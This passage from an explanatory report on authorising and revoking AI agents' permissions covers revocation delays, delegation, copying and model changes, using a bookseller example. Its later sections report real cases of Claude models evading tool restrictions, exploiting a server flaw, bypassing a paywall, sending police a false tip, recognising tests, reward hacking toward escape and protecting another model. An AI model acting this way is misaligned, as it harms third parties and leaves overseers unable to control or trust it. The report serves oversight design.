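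Asor describes offline tokens and an online server as "halves of one design", and a company can use both. The bookseller's requests already pass through one enforcement point that has to keep running totals, so an online server would add little inconvenience. Tokens would be more useful if the bookseller hired an outside firm to maintain its databases. The firm's agents could give tokens to their own helpers without contacting the bookseller each time, and the bookseller could still trace every request back to the warrant that Whitcombe issued.

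## Revocation: ending an agent's authority

Tracing a harmful request to a warrant does not stop the next request. Suppose that at 02:00 Lindqvist, the bookseller's database operations manager, learns that the session log contains evidence for a fraud investigation. The database agent has been deleting old rows from that log all evening, as its warrant allows, and has not yet reached its limit for the night.

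People use "revocation" for at least five things that Lindqvist might now want. *Expiry* ends the warrant at the time written in it, 05:00, which is three hours too late. *Suspension* temporarily stops the agent from using the warrant, and Lindqvist can lift it in the morning. *Withdrawal* permanently ends the grant or one part of it, such as the permission to delete rows. Withdrawal does not necessarily halt a deletion that the database has already started, so Lindqvist may also need to *stop work under way*. To recover the rows already deleted, someone must *undo the effects* by restoring a backup, which the agent cannot do after losing its authority.

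Withdrawing an agent's authority should not erase the agent's history. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that a retired agent's records remain available for audit. Fraud investigators, for example, could use those records to see which rows the agent deleted.

Revocation is also how a principal ends an agency relationship at common law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" for AI agents, in which the document that revokes authority also settles the legal status of the agent's earlier acts and anything it attempts afterwards. If no document settles this, a sensible default is the rule for contracting officers, whose properly signed contracts survive the loss of their warrants.

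### How a withdrawal reaches the enforcement point

A token's signature remains valid after the issuer withdraws the permission, so the enforcement point needs another way to tell that the permission has ended. There are five main methods.

| Method | What ends the authority | Longest delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | The token expires and the issuer refuses a new one | The token's remaining lifetime | Frequent renewals |
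| Revocation list | The token appears on a list of withdrawn tokens | Until the next update arrives | An enforcement point can miss an update |
| Live check | The issuer answers "no" when the enforcement point asks about a request | Almost none | Work stops, or goes unchecked, if the issuer is unreachable |
| Regular signal | A signal that keeps the token valid stops coming | Until the last signal goes stale | A network fault can stop a healthy agent |
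| Limited number of actions | The allowance runs out and the issuer refuses a new one | No fixed time | Busy agents need frequent renewals |

Short-lived tokens are the simplest way to end an agent's authority, but agents often lack them. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that agents' tokens typically last longer than those for human sessions and are more likely to pass through untrusted systems. Niyikiza warns in the draft on agents' tokens that a token valid for 24 hours gives its holder 24 hours of authority, however narrow its scope.

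An enforcement point can fetch a revocation list at intervals, or the issuer can push each withdrawal to it immediately. Pushing is faster, but a lost message leaves the old permission in force, so it needs a backup. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) modelled 1,000 enforcement points with a fifth of the notices suppressed. Pushing with an independent repair channel let through about 0.9 outdated calls per enforcement point, compared with 50.5 when the enforcement points regularly fetched a log, but it used a third more messages. When half the notices were suppressed, the repair traffic exceeded the study's preset limit.

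The regular signal, or heartbeat, suits agents that create helpers. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) ties a helper's credential to repeated proof that its parent agent is still running. The enforcement point needs only a stored public key and its own clock to check that the latest proof is recent enough. Deochake designed this for "zombie agents", helpers that keep using their authority for minutes or hours after an operator shuts down their parent. The operator does not need a list of the helpers, because they all lose their authority when the parent's signal stops.

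### Counting the calls that get through

How much harm a delay allows depends on how fast the agents work. Suppose *k* agents each make *r* calls a second, and the enforcement point starts refusing them *T* seconds after the withdrawal. Each agent can make *rT* calls in that time. If each also has only *n* calls left before it must ask the issuer for more, it stops at *n* if that is the smaller number. The number of calls that follow the withdrawal is therefore at most:

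k × min(rT, n)

If revocation takes 60 seconds to take effect, ten agents each making 5 calls a second can make 10 × 5 × 60 = 3,000 calls in that time. If each agent has only 50 calls left, they can make at most 10 × 50 = 500.

With these numbers, each agent uses up its 50 calls in 10 seconds, so shortening the delay from 60 seconds to 20 would not change the maximum. Shortening it to 5 seconds would halve the maximum to 250 calls. Having all ten agents share one allowance of 50 calls would cut the maximum to 50, but only if the system reserves each call from that allowance in one step, as Zhou and Zhang recommend for any shared limit.

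The formula counts only calls made after the withdrawal, and much of the harm may come earlier. If Lindqvist takes ten minutes to notice a problem, the same ten agents can make 30,000 calls before anyone revokes their authority, provided the issuer keeps renewing their allowances. The formula also counts all calls equally, although some do far more damage than others, so the bookseller still needs its nightly limit on deleted rows.

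*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares four ways of ending authority in a simulation. The idea comes from computer processors, which keep local copies of data and need a way to discard a copy when the original changes. A token is likewise a local copy of a permission. The simulation divides time into steps called ticks and counts the operations that agents carry out after the authority withdraws their permission. The figures below are averages of ten runs.

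| Method | Sales agent | Payment agents | Sudden burst of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast the withdrawal | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Let a timed token expire | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Check with the authority at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Limit the number of operations | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

In the sales case, one agent performs 100 operations per tick and loses its permission at the start. A broadcast takes 5 ticks to arrive, the timed token lasts 60 ticks, and the operation limit is 50. The results match the predictions exactly, but this is a weak test because the simulated agent works at a constant speed and the simulation does the same multiplication as the formula.

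The payment case has ten agents, with authority passed down through three levels, and each agent acts in about half of the ticks. At that rate, an allowance of 60 operations lasts about 120 ticks, the same as the timed token, so the operation limit did no better than the token. Operation limits help most with fast agents.

In the third case, activity jumps to 12 operations per tick, and a monitoring score automatically triggers the withdrawal. Checking at intervals did better than broadcasting because the next check came about two ticks after the withdrawal, while the broadcast took ten. Timed tokens did very poorly, but this is weak evidence about expiry in general, because Parakhin gave the token a lifetime of 3,000 ticks in a 300-tick simulation, so it could never expire.

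Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not rely on tokens that are limited only by time. This is good advice where the extra work of renewing tokens is acceptable. If a renewal takes as long as one operation, tokens that each allow 50 operations add about 2% to the agent's work, and tokens that allow 10 add about 10%. But Parakhin points out that an attacker who controls an agent could use the allowed operations to do the most damage. Revocation also doesn't remove what an agent has learned, so an agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents.

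### Delivered but not enforced

The delay *T* lasts until every relevant enforcement point refuses the agent's requests, but a control panel may show success much earlier. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, the system queues a notice, a receiver acknowledges the notice, the receiver stores it, every enforcement point applies it, and no further effects occur. They count a revocation as complete only when there is evidence from both the enforcement points and the files or databases the agent could have changed.

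The researchers tested the difference on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four enforcement points. The researchers then blocked the connection between the second receiver and its enforcement points, leaving everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, so revocation appeared complete from the sender's side. Of 225 calls in total, 112 went to the disconnected enforcement points, which allowed all of them, and each of the 112 changed a file or a database. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a fresh set of machines. Once the researchers restored the connection, the enforcement points refused every call.

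The share of calls that got through, about half, reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the receivers, not how often such faults occur in practice. A smaller test with a live agent showed the same pattern. The enforcement point refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation reached it. When the revocation got no further than the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 of them changed something.

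To avoid falsely reporting success, the bookseller could have its control panel show "revoked" only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. This is easy with one enforcement point, but with several the panel also needs a complete list of them, because any missing from the list could keep accepting the old token without anyone noticing.

### Offline checking against prompt withdrawal

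A revocation notice cannot reach an enforcement point that is cut off from the network, which is a problem for tokens it checks offline. The attenuating-token draft leaves the revocation of individual tokens outside its scope and recommends short lifetimes instead. A company gives up the ability to cancel tokens individually so that it can verify a chain when the authorisation server is down, a trade-off Niyikiza calls "inherent in the verification model". If someone steals the issuer's signing key, the company should replace the key and reissue its tokens.

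Niyikiza suggests that a companion document may later define a way to revoke a token and every token made from it without revoking the same agent's unrelated tokens. The enforcement point would apply the revocation, so the issuer would not need to know which helpers exist, but the enforcement point would still have to be notified.

When an enforcement point loses contact with the issuer, a company has to choose between refusing requests that may be legitimate and allowing requests whose authority may have been revoked. A system that uses heartbeats refuses requests automatically, because authority lapses when the signals stop for any reason. For high-impact work, Liu and colleagues suggest pausing new calls until the enforcement points confirm a revocation, or checking each call with the issuer, but they do not recommend one policy for every case.

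A reasonable compromise is to check for revocation more strictly when an action could do more harm. An agent could go on reading performance data for a few minutes on a token checked offline, but an enforcement point should block deletions unless it has recent confirmation that the permission is still valid. This adds less overhead than it seems to, because enforcement points that share a record of past deletions have to stay connected anyway and can receive revocations over the same connection.

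### Withdrawing one of several grants

Suppose the bookseller's finance agent and customer service agent have each given a reporting agent permission to read the orders database, and the reporting agent has passed that permission to a helper that draws charts. The finance agent then withdraws its grant. The reporting agent and its helper should still be able to read the database under the customer service agent's grant, but software that cancels all access derived from a withdrawn grant would cut them both off.

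Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the grants as a network of arrows leading from a trusted issuer to each agent. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid grants leads to it. Let *G* be the network, let *e* be the grant to withdraw, and let reach(G) be the set of agents that such paths lead to. The agents that should lose their authority are:

L(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

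To work out the effect of withdrawing a grant, the software follows all the paths once with the grant in place and once without it. Any agent it reaches the first time but not the second loses its authority. If finance withdraws its grant, the reporting agent and the chart helper keep their authority because a path still reaches them through customer service.

Revocation can also stop too few programs when a chain of grants crosses into another company. Suppose the bookseller's reporting agent gets its authority only from finance and has passed some of it to a chart helper that belongs to an outside firm. If finance withdraws its grant, both programs should stop. But if the bookseller's software follows only grants made within the bookseller, it will stop the reporting agent and leave the chart helper running.

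When a company withdraws several grants at once, the software should remove all of them before tracing which agents still have authority. If finance and customer service both withdraw their grants, for example, the reporting agent has no authority left. But software that checks each withdrawal separately against the original network will find another path both times and report that no agent loses authority. In randomly generated networks, this faulty method missed at least one agent that should have lost authority in about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated batches. The error matters most in an emergency, when a company is likely to withdraw many grants together.

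Liu and colleagues tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph, a software framework for agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 320 withdrawals, the affected agent still had authority from another source. VERA preserved the agent's access every time, whereas cancelling everything below the withdrawn grant always cut it off. Over a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, cancelling everything below the grant was exactly right 35.7% of the time. Stopping at the company's boundary was right 49.0% of the time, but it left some agents running in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed that boundary.

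The researchers designed these workflows themselves, so the percentages do not measure how often the problem arises in business. For a network of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took about half a second. An enforcement point does this work once, when the withdrawal arrives, not at every call.

VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If the bookseller requires authority from both departments before an agent may email customer records, withdrawing either grant should end the permission, but the formula would keep it in force while the other grant remained. The formula is also unsuitable when someone has stolen an agent's key, because the company should then cut off the agent completely, however many departments still want its services.

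### Work that outlives its permission

Even an exact withdrawal may come too late to stop work the agent has already handed to another system. Suppose that at 01:55 the database agent reserves 100 GB of storage from a cloud supplier, and its confirmation of the purchase goes into a queue. At 02:00 Lindqvist withdraws the warrant and shuts down the agent. The token no longer works and the program has stopped, but at 02:03 the queue delivers the confirmation and the supplier charges the company. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found a similar problem in existing agent frameworks, which could report a run as cancelled or timed out and still let a tool's effect occur afterwards.

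Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out a procedure for establishing that a withdrawn grant can no longer cause anything new. They call this condition *root-scoped quiescence*, where the root is the original source of authority. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The issuer's ledger permanently retires the current version of the grant, so nobody can create or widen authority under it. The same entry fixes a list of the messages already sent under that grant.
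2. A coordinator identifies every task, queued message, timer and reservation that relies on the retired grant.
3. Each system that can carry out an effect sets up a *fence*, a point in its own log after which it rejects anything relying on the retired grant. It issues receipts for any outstanding acts that it accepted before the fence.
4. The coordinator matches each message on the list with exactly one outcome, which may be acceptance, rejection or expiry.
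5. It combines signed reports from all the systems and reaches a verdict.

The matching in step 4 is needed because the confirmation might still be travelling between the bookseller's server and the supplier. The server could then correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the supplier that it has nothing waiting, but the purchase would still go through.

The verdict is "quiescent" if all the evidence is present and nothing remains open. It is "not quiescent" if the coordinator finds live work, such as an unmatched message, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never turns missing evidence into a "quiescent" verdict. A task with a second source of authority can continue only after the system formally switches it to that source for the same remaining operation. Otherwise the old grant could remain in effect under another name.

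Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases on a local program. In two cases, the program only cancelled the job, and a scheduled effect still occurred after the worker acknowledged the cancellation. In a third, the ledger retired the grant but there was no fence, and the effect still occurred. With both the retirement and the fence, the program rejected the same effect, including after a restart and when another process tried to act on outdated information. The order of events was the same in each comparison, so the fence accounted for the different outcome. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

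No outside supplier took part in these tests. Zhu and Wang also give a mathematical proof, but it holds only if a company meets certain conditions, above all having a complete list of the systems the agent's work can affect. If a cloud supplier offers no way to set a fence or look up the state of a reservation, the verdict will remain "indeterminate". The bookseller could depend less on the supplier by sending the final confirmation through its own enforcement point, which would check the warrant again just before the purchase.

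Even after a verdict of "quiescent", other agents may still be running under other grants, the maintenance may be unfinished, and the rows deleted before 02:00 are still gone. Zhu and Wang treat reversing earlier effects as a separate job that needs its own authority.

### Stopping a job halfway

Stopping an agent quickly can itself cause damage. If the database agent is moving data to a replacement disk, cutting it off may leave some records on the old disk and some on the new one. If it has taken a spare copy of the database offline for a restart, the shop has less protection until someone brings the copy back online. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a warning from the legal scholar Noam Kolt that ending an agent's work may be costly or impractical where it would cause significant economic loss.

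Databases already provide some protection through *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. If Lindqvist interrupts a 50,000-row deletion that runs as one transaction, the database restores all 50,000 rows. A longer job usually consists of many transactions and can be stopped between them, but only someone who understands the job knows which stopping points are safe.

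The issuer should therefore decide in advance how each long job ends. For the bookseller, a deletion could stop at once and let the database reverse the unfinished batch. An index rebuild could run to the end if less than five minutes remained. A move between disks could pause after the current file and alert the on-call engineer. Ordinary software should carry out these steps under a separate grant that covers nothing else. If the agent kept that authority, it would be choosing when to stop even though someone had just decided not to trust it.

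How much authority to revoke, and how quickly, also depends on the reason. The agent deleting the session log has done nothing wrong, so Lindqvist can withdraw its permission to delete rows and let it finish an index rebuild. If an attacker had taken control of the agent, it would be better to revoke all its permissions immediately and repair a half-finished job by hand, because each further call could do more damage.

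### People, triggers and false alarms

The power to suspend an agent should be easier to get than the power to restore it, because a mistaken suspension loses some maintenance time, while mistakenly restoring a compromised agent could lead to the loss of customers' records. Under the bookseller's warrant, Lindqvist or the on-call engineer can suspend the agent at any time, so nobody has to wake Whitcombe, who issued it. Whitcombe, or someone with Whitcombe's authority, should decide whether to withdraw the warrant permanently.

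However, not everyone should be able to stop an agent, because an outsider who could forge revocations could shut down the bookseller's maintenance at any time. VERA accepts a revocation only if it is signed by the organisation that made the grant, and in its tests it rejected all 500 attempts by unauthorised signers. A company that gives authority to an outside firm's agent can therefore revoke its own grant but not those made by the firm's other customers.

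People are often too slow to be the only safeguard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists events that could trigger revocation automatically, including the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a leaked credential, unusual patterns of calls, detection of a malicious instruction, and a change to the agent's prompt or model. Software can reliably check some of these, such as whether a task has ended, but others involve guesswork. An unusual pattern of calls may come from an attack or from a rush of orders for a popular novel that has just gone on sale.

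Guesses about when to revoke authority produce false alarms. In one test in *Optional Traps* (2026), a legitimate agent used a planted credential intended to catch attackers, and the defence cut off that agent too. The bookseller's rule, which suspends the agent after five refused requests in ten minutes, has a similar weakness. The agent might trigger it by retrying a command with an unlisted setting. An attacker who wants to stop the maintenance might also plant text that leads the agent to make five forbidden requests.

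Automatic withdrawal makes sense for factual triggers, such as the end of a task. For uncertain ones, suspension is usually better, because an engineer can review the evidence and lift it. The bookseller could also match the response to the risk. After an unusual burst of calls, it could suspend only deletions and still let the agent read performance data. Lindqvist would need to count mistaken suspensions, because engineers who are woken every night by false alarms will eventually switch the trigger off.

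## The holder: what changes when it is software

The bookseller's warrant names "Database maintenance agent, release 4.2" as its holder, and a change to the agent's model suspends the warrant. Nobody needed such a clause for William Boyce, who carried his record from ship to ship and had a livelihood to lose. But a program can change mid-job, or run in a hundred places at once, and still present the same name and a valid token.

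### What the name refers to

The signing key is the easiest part of an agent to check, but the least informative. It proves that a request came from a program that can use the key, even if somebody has replaced everything else in that program. The model is a better candidate for the holder because it chooses the actions. But one model can serve as the bookseller's database agent and its customer service agent at the same time, with different instructions and tools. Defining the holder as a single running copy is too narrow, since the agent would lose its warrant whenever a server restarted.

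*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats the holder as the model together with its *harness*, the surrounding software that contains its instructions, memory and tools and turns its output into actions. This is probably the most useful definition for an issuer, because a change to any of these parts can change how the agent uses its authority. However, if a warrant applied only to an exact digital fingerprint of the model and harness, the agent would lose it the first time it saved a note to its memory.

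Zhang and Zhang therefore have the issuer list the kinds of change that leave the grant in force. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, however small. They suggest watching six things: what controls the agent's choices (its model, instructions and long-term memory), its tools, its helpers, the stage its task has reached, the sources that influence it, and the safeguards around it. Some of these can change while the agent stays the same. For example, a coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it keeps the same model and tools, but its mistakes now affect other people.

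### A hundred copies

Suppose the database agent has 150,000 rows left in the night's allowance at 23:30 and starts a hundred copies of itself to clear the session log faster. If each copy inherits the full remaining allowance, together they can delete 15 million rows while each stays within its limit.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose that copying should divide authority and never multiply it. A ledger outside the agent registers each version or copy as a separate *generation*, with its own number, parent and share of the authority. If rᵢ is the amount that copy i may still use, the ledger enforces this rule for every limited resource:

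spent + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ granted

With equal shares, each of the hundred copies could delete at most 1,500 rows. The original loses its authority in the same step that gives the copies theirs.

Fixed shares waste some of the allowance when one copy runs out of work before the others, so a shared count is better if all the copies use the same enforcement point. Zhu and Wang's general model allows a hundred copies to all delete rows, but their prototype is too strict for this job because it lets only one active copy hold any given type of permission.

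If the agent is copied, its warrant should remain valid, but the copies should share one allowance or each get part of it. Each copy should have its own key so that Lindqvist can trace and stop it individually.

Copies of one model do not all behave alike. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Someone who watched only one of the other 34 runs might have thought the model safe.

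### A new model overnight

If the supplier replaces the model at 02:30, the enforcement point should suspend the warrant until someone has tested the new model with the existing harness. Whitcombe could exempt specified kinds of minor updates in advance. The tests should cover more than skill because, as Zhang and Zhang point out, competence doesn't show that an agent can resist malicious text or that it deserves the trust its predecessor had.

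The bookseller's software sends requests to a named model on the supplier's computers. The supplier could put a different model behind the same name, and the bookseller may not notice. The suspension clause is reliable only if the contract requires the supplier to keep the version fixed and give notice before changing it.

Once the new version has passed its tests, it takes over the old version's authority. If the new version gets its authority before the old one loses it, both can act for a while. If the old one loses it first, neither can. To avoid both problems, Zhu and Wang make the two changes a single entry in the ledger. They stopped their program at 16 points during a handover, and it always recovered with exactly one version holding authority, the old one 12 times and the new one 4 times. Whatever the old version has used also counts against the new version's limit. In one test,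 the old version had used 90 of its 100 units, and the new version could use only the remaining 10.

### An agent that rewrites its instructions

Many agents save lessons from their work. Suppose the database agent finds that deleting rows in larger batches is quicker and adds this to its standing instructions. Its key, model and tools stay the same. Zhang and Zhang focus on whether the new text can influence a later protected action. This rule can affect later deletions, so adding it should suspend the agent's permission to delete until someone has reviewed the rule. A passing remark about a slow search probably wouldn't require a suspension.

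Zhu and Wang require approval from someone the agent does not control. Neither the agent nor a copy of it can be the reviewer. The revised version stays in quarantine during the review, but the old version can continue the night's work under the old instructions.

People also pick up new habits without losing their warrants, but their habits usually change slowly and in front of colleagues. An agent can adopt a new rule between one command and the next. Zhang and Zhang cite research finding that even harmless experience can make self-improving agents less safe in high-risk settings, so reviewing only the changes that look suspicious would be a mistake.

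### Back to an earlier state

At 03:00 a new version of the agent starts to make errors, and the on-call engineer restores last week's version, which the company has tested and used for months. The danger is that old records return with it. If the restored files include a deletion count of zero for tonight, the agent could delete another 500,000 rows. A permission that Lindqvist withdrew at 02:00 might also come back.

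In Zhu and Wang's design, restored software counts as a new generation, even though its files are old. It gets a new number, and its old warrant stays invalid. It needs a new authorisation, which can cover only the unspent part of the allowance and can't bring back withdrawn permissions.

The design also requires new evidence that the restored version is fit to use, because someone may have discovered a weakness in it since the company last tested it. This requirement may slow the response to an emergency, but the bookseller could avoid the delay by keeping one fallback version tested and ready.

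### How simpler rules compare

Zhu and Wang tested their ledger on 32 cases, of which a correct system should allow 14 and refuse 18. They compared the ledger with four simpler rules.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the authority for the whole session | 14 of 32 | Allowed all 18 violations |
| End the authority after any change | 18 of 32 | Refused all 14 legitimate cases |
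| Revoke along the chain of delegation | 23 of 32 | Missed weakened controls, copying, overlapping versions and rollback |
| Check each new version separately against a ceiling | 29 of 32 | Missed copying and two cases of inherited authority |
| Zhu and Wang's ledger | 32 of 32 | None |

The researchers wrote the cases and the simplified rival rules themselves, so the perfect score mainly shows that their program does what they designed it to do. The separate ceiling probably looks better here than it would in practice, because only a few of the cases involve several versions at once, and a company whose agents copy themselves all day would run into that weakness constantly. The ledger made the same 32 decisions when the researchers connected it to two public systems for self-modifying agents. It can ensure that an independent reviewer approved a new version, but not that the reviewer was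 right.

The fourth premise of the argument for warrants, that the holder remains what the issuer vetted, is therefore not true of software by default. An issuer can come close to making it true by using an outside system that tracks changes to the software and suspends the warrant after any unapproved change.

### Trust earned below a ceiling

Contracting officers can earn higher spending limits as they gain experience. Zhang and Zhang would let agents earn authority too, but only up to a limit that no amount of good performance can raise. Let *B* be everything the issuer is willing to permit under the grant, and let *P*ₚ be the authority that the system proposes to give the agent now. The agent's active authority *P* is whatever the two have in common:

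P = Pₚ ∩ B

The system can narrow the active authority at any time but can widen it only on the kind of evidence the grant specifies. Whitcombe might set the ceiling at 500,000 rows a night, start the agent at 50,000 and raise its allowance after each fortnight without a mistake. Going above 500,000 would require a new warrant.

An attacker who controlled the agent could behave well for months to earn the full allowance. Zhang and Zhang therefore argue that evidence the agent can produce itself, such as a record of successful clean-ups, does not reduce the worst case. Whitcombe should choose a ceiling that the company could survive losing, even while the agent's current allowance is much smaller. An outside audit or a fresh human approval could justify a lower estimate of the worst case. Zhang and Zhang's argument is purely formal, and they have not yet measured how often ordinary changes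 would suspend a grant.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to its test results. The system checks whether each result is still valid and whether it applies to present conditions. Suppose an agent that trades shares passed its tests in calm markets. When prices become turbulent, those results no longer apply, even though the agent has not changed. The system could then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or let it only recommend trades, and restore its authority later.

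This approach might have helped the bookseller on the night the novel went on sale. If the agent had passed its tests at normal traffic, a tenfold rise in orders could have meant that it needed approval to rebuild an index. Someone would still have had to record the test traffic as a condition, but that takes less foresight than predicting what might go wrong on a busy night.

Shajari also numbers each change in authority, so an enforcement point can refuse an order approved under number 41 if number 42 took effect while the order was queued. In tests with a simulated broker, the system stopped outdated orders and reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed. The tests covered one field and checked that the software worked, not that it prevented harm.

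### Examinations, service and evaluations

The Air Force's written test for contracting officers has only 25 questions, but the Air Force also requires years of work experience. That experience provides evidence from situations no examiner chose, and the same person who gained the experience will hold the warrant.

An agent can take far more tests than a person can. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents with more autonomy should face more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. It presents this as a design requirement, not a finding. The Air Force similarly asks more of officers with higher warrant ceilings.

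Testers need many runs because an agent's conduct varies from run to run. If a model misbehaves in 9 runs out of 43 and the runs are independent, it has about a 31% chance of behaving well in five runs in a row. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs.

More runs won't help if the model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. According to the system card (safety documentation) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic did not report full results for one set of extreme scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested, and the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among the limitations of its own assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that some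 harmful behaviour may appear only in particular contexts. People also behave better during inspections, but a boatswain would have found it hard to sustain that behaviour through years at sea.

The closest equivalent to years of service is supervised work on the real job. The bookseller's agent could propose commands for a month while an engineer decided whether to run them, then work alone with small allowances. But the record of that work would apply only to the version that did it. If the supplier replaced the model every few weeks, the agent would never build up much of a record. Shajari's system reduces retesting by tracking which results depend on which parts of the agent, but a new model could affect nearly all the results.

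### Redirection and punishment

A vetted agent can start serving someone else's purposes without any change to its model, tools or instructions. It receives both its orders and its working material as text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so an attacker's text can trick it into misusing its authority (the "confused deputy" problem). People can deceive or bribe a human officer, but an officer does not normally come under someone's control just by reading their letter. If the agent saves the attacker's text to its memory, the text may still affect it after the job ends. Zhang and Zhang recommend tracking where text came from, restricting what an agent can store, and reviewing high-impact actions.

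Punishment is also a weak way to control an agent. Shajari argues that organisations can give employees wide discretion partly because employees have professional duties and supervisors, and can lose their jobs and reputations. Software can reproduce some of these controls, such as requiring a second person's approval, but an agent has no salary or career to lose. Withdrawing its warrant limits further damage, but there is little reason to think this would deter the agent or its copies.

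Training can change an agent's behaviour, but the supplier controls the training, and badly designed rewards can make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. When Anthropic added a monitor to its regular training, it had to design the monitor so that the model would not learn to evade it.

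### Claude at a restriction

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic's account of its own models, is useful evidence of what capable agents do when a restriction gets in their way. It describes four types of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

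According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a similar case, in which Claude requested, without authorisation, a token to query a dashboard of vote counts that are normally sold.

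The best-documented form submission was a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a message claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page did not contain a description. The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

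Claude's instructions in that test prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A warrant that allows only the actions it lists would have blocked the tip. The shortened links are harder to deal with because they hide their destinations, so the enforcement point has to check both the link and the page it leads to.

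Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier. Such cases may also be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, puts attempts to circumvent restrictions at under 0.01% of the model's outputs. But even at a rate just below that, a hundred agents that each produced 10,000 outputs in a night would make almost 100 attempts.

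After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Fortune reports that the company was also changing its training. In August, after the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had already built a classifier, an automated filter, for its test environments that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also asked outside testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that the internet is unavailable, which the model may discover to be false.

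Testers also had to check that each task was possible, because agents often look for another route when it isn't. For the same reason, the bookseller could give its agent an acceptable way to fail, such as sending the on-call engineer a report explaining why it could not finish.

### Where software is the better holder

A contracting officer with a $5 million ceiling can still sign an order for $6 million and leave the lawyers to deal with it. An enforcement point can refuse an agent's order before the supplier sees it. Zhang and Zhang prove that even a hostile agent cannot exceed its issuer's ceiling if four conditions hold:

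- Every protected action passes through the enforcement point.
- The enforcement point correctly identifies everything the action could do.
- Any authority the agent passes on stays within the issuer's limits.
- The agent cannot alter the enforcement point.

No one can offer a comparable guarantee about a human officer. The proof does not show that an action within the ceiling is sensible, so it would not have prevented the index rebuild on the night of the book launch.

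Software can also record everything an agent does. Zhu and Wang's ledger issues a receipt that ties each protected action to the exact version that took it. Companies can search such records on a scale impossible with human staff. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. But an earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed some relevant ones, so the company did not find a January incident until August. A complete log helps little in an emergency unless a person or program is checking it at the time.

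A company can sometimes undo what a model has learned. A navy could retrain a careless gunner, but it could not do this. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company went back to a version from three days earlier, before the model had picked up the habit, and changed the training tasks.

Unlike one of NASA's trusted agents, an AI agent has no promotion to lose by rejecting a doubtful weld, which removes one source of pressure on its technical judgement. But it may still be biased. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes models that acted against a user's instructions to protect another model or influence an evaluation. An agent's persistence also biases it towards finishing the job, much like the schedule pressure that NASA wanted its warrant holders to resist.

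Managers can put pressure on an agent more directly than on an engineer. A project team that dislikes an engineer's objections has to persuade the engineer, appeal to a superior or arrange a transfer. If the team controls an agent's settings, it can reword the instructions or switch models until the agent approves the design. Someone outside the project should therefore control the agent's model and instructions, for the same reason that NASA paid its warrant holders from outside the projects they checked.

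## Accountability: who answers for the agent's acts

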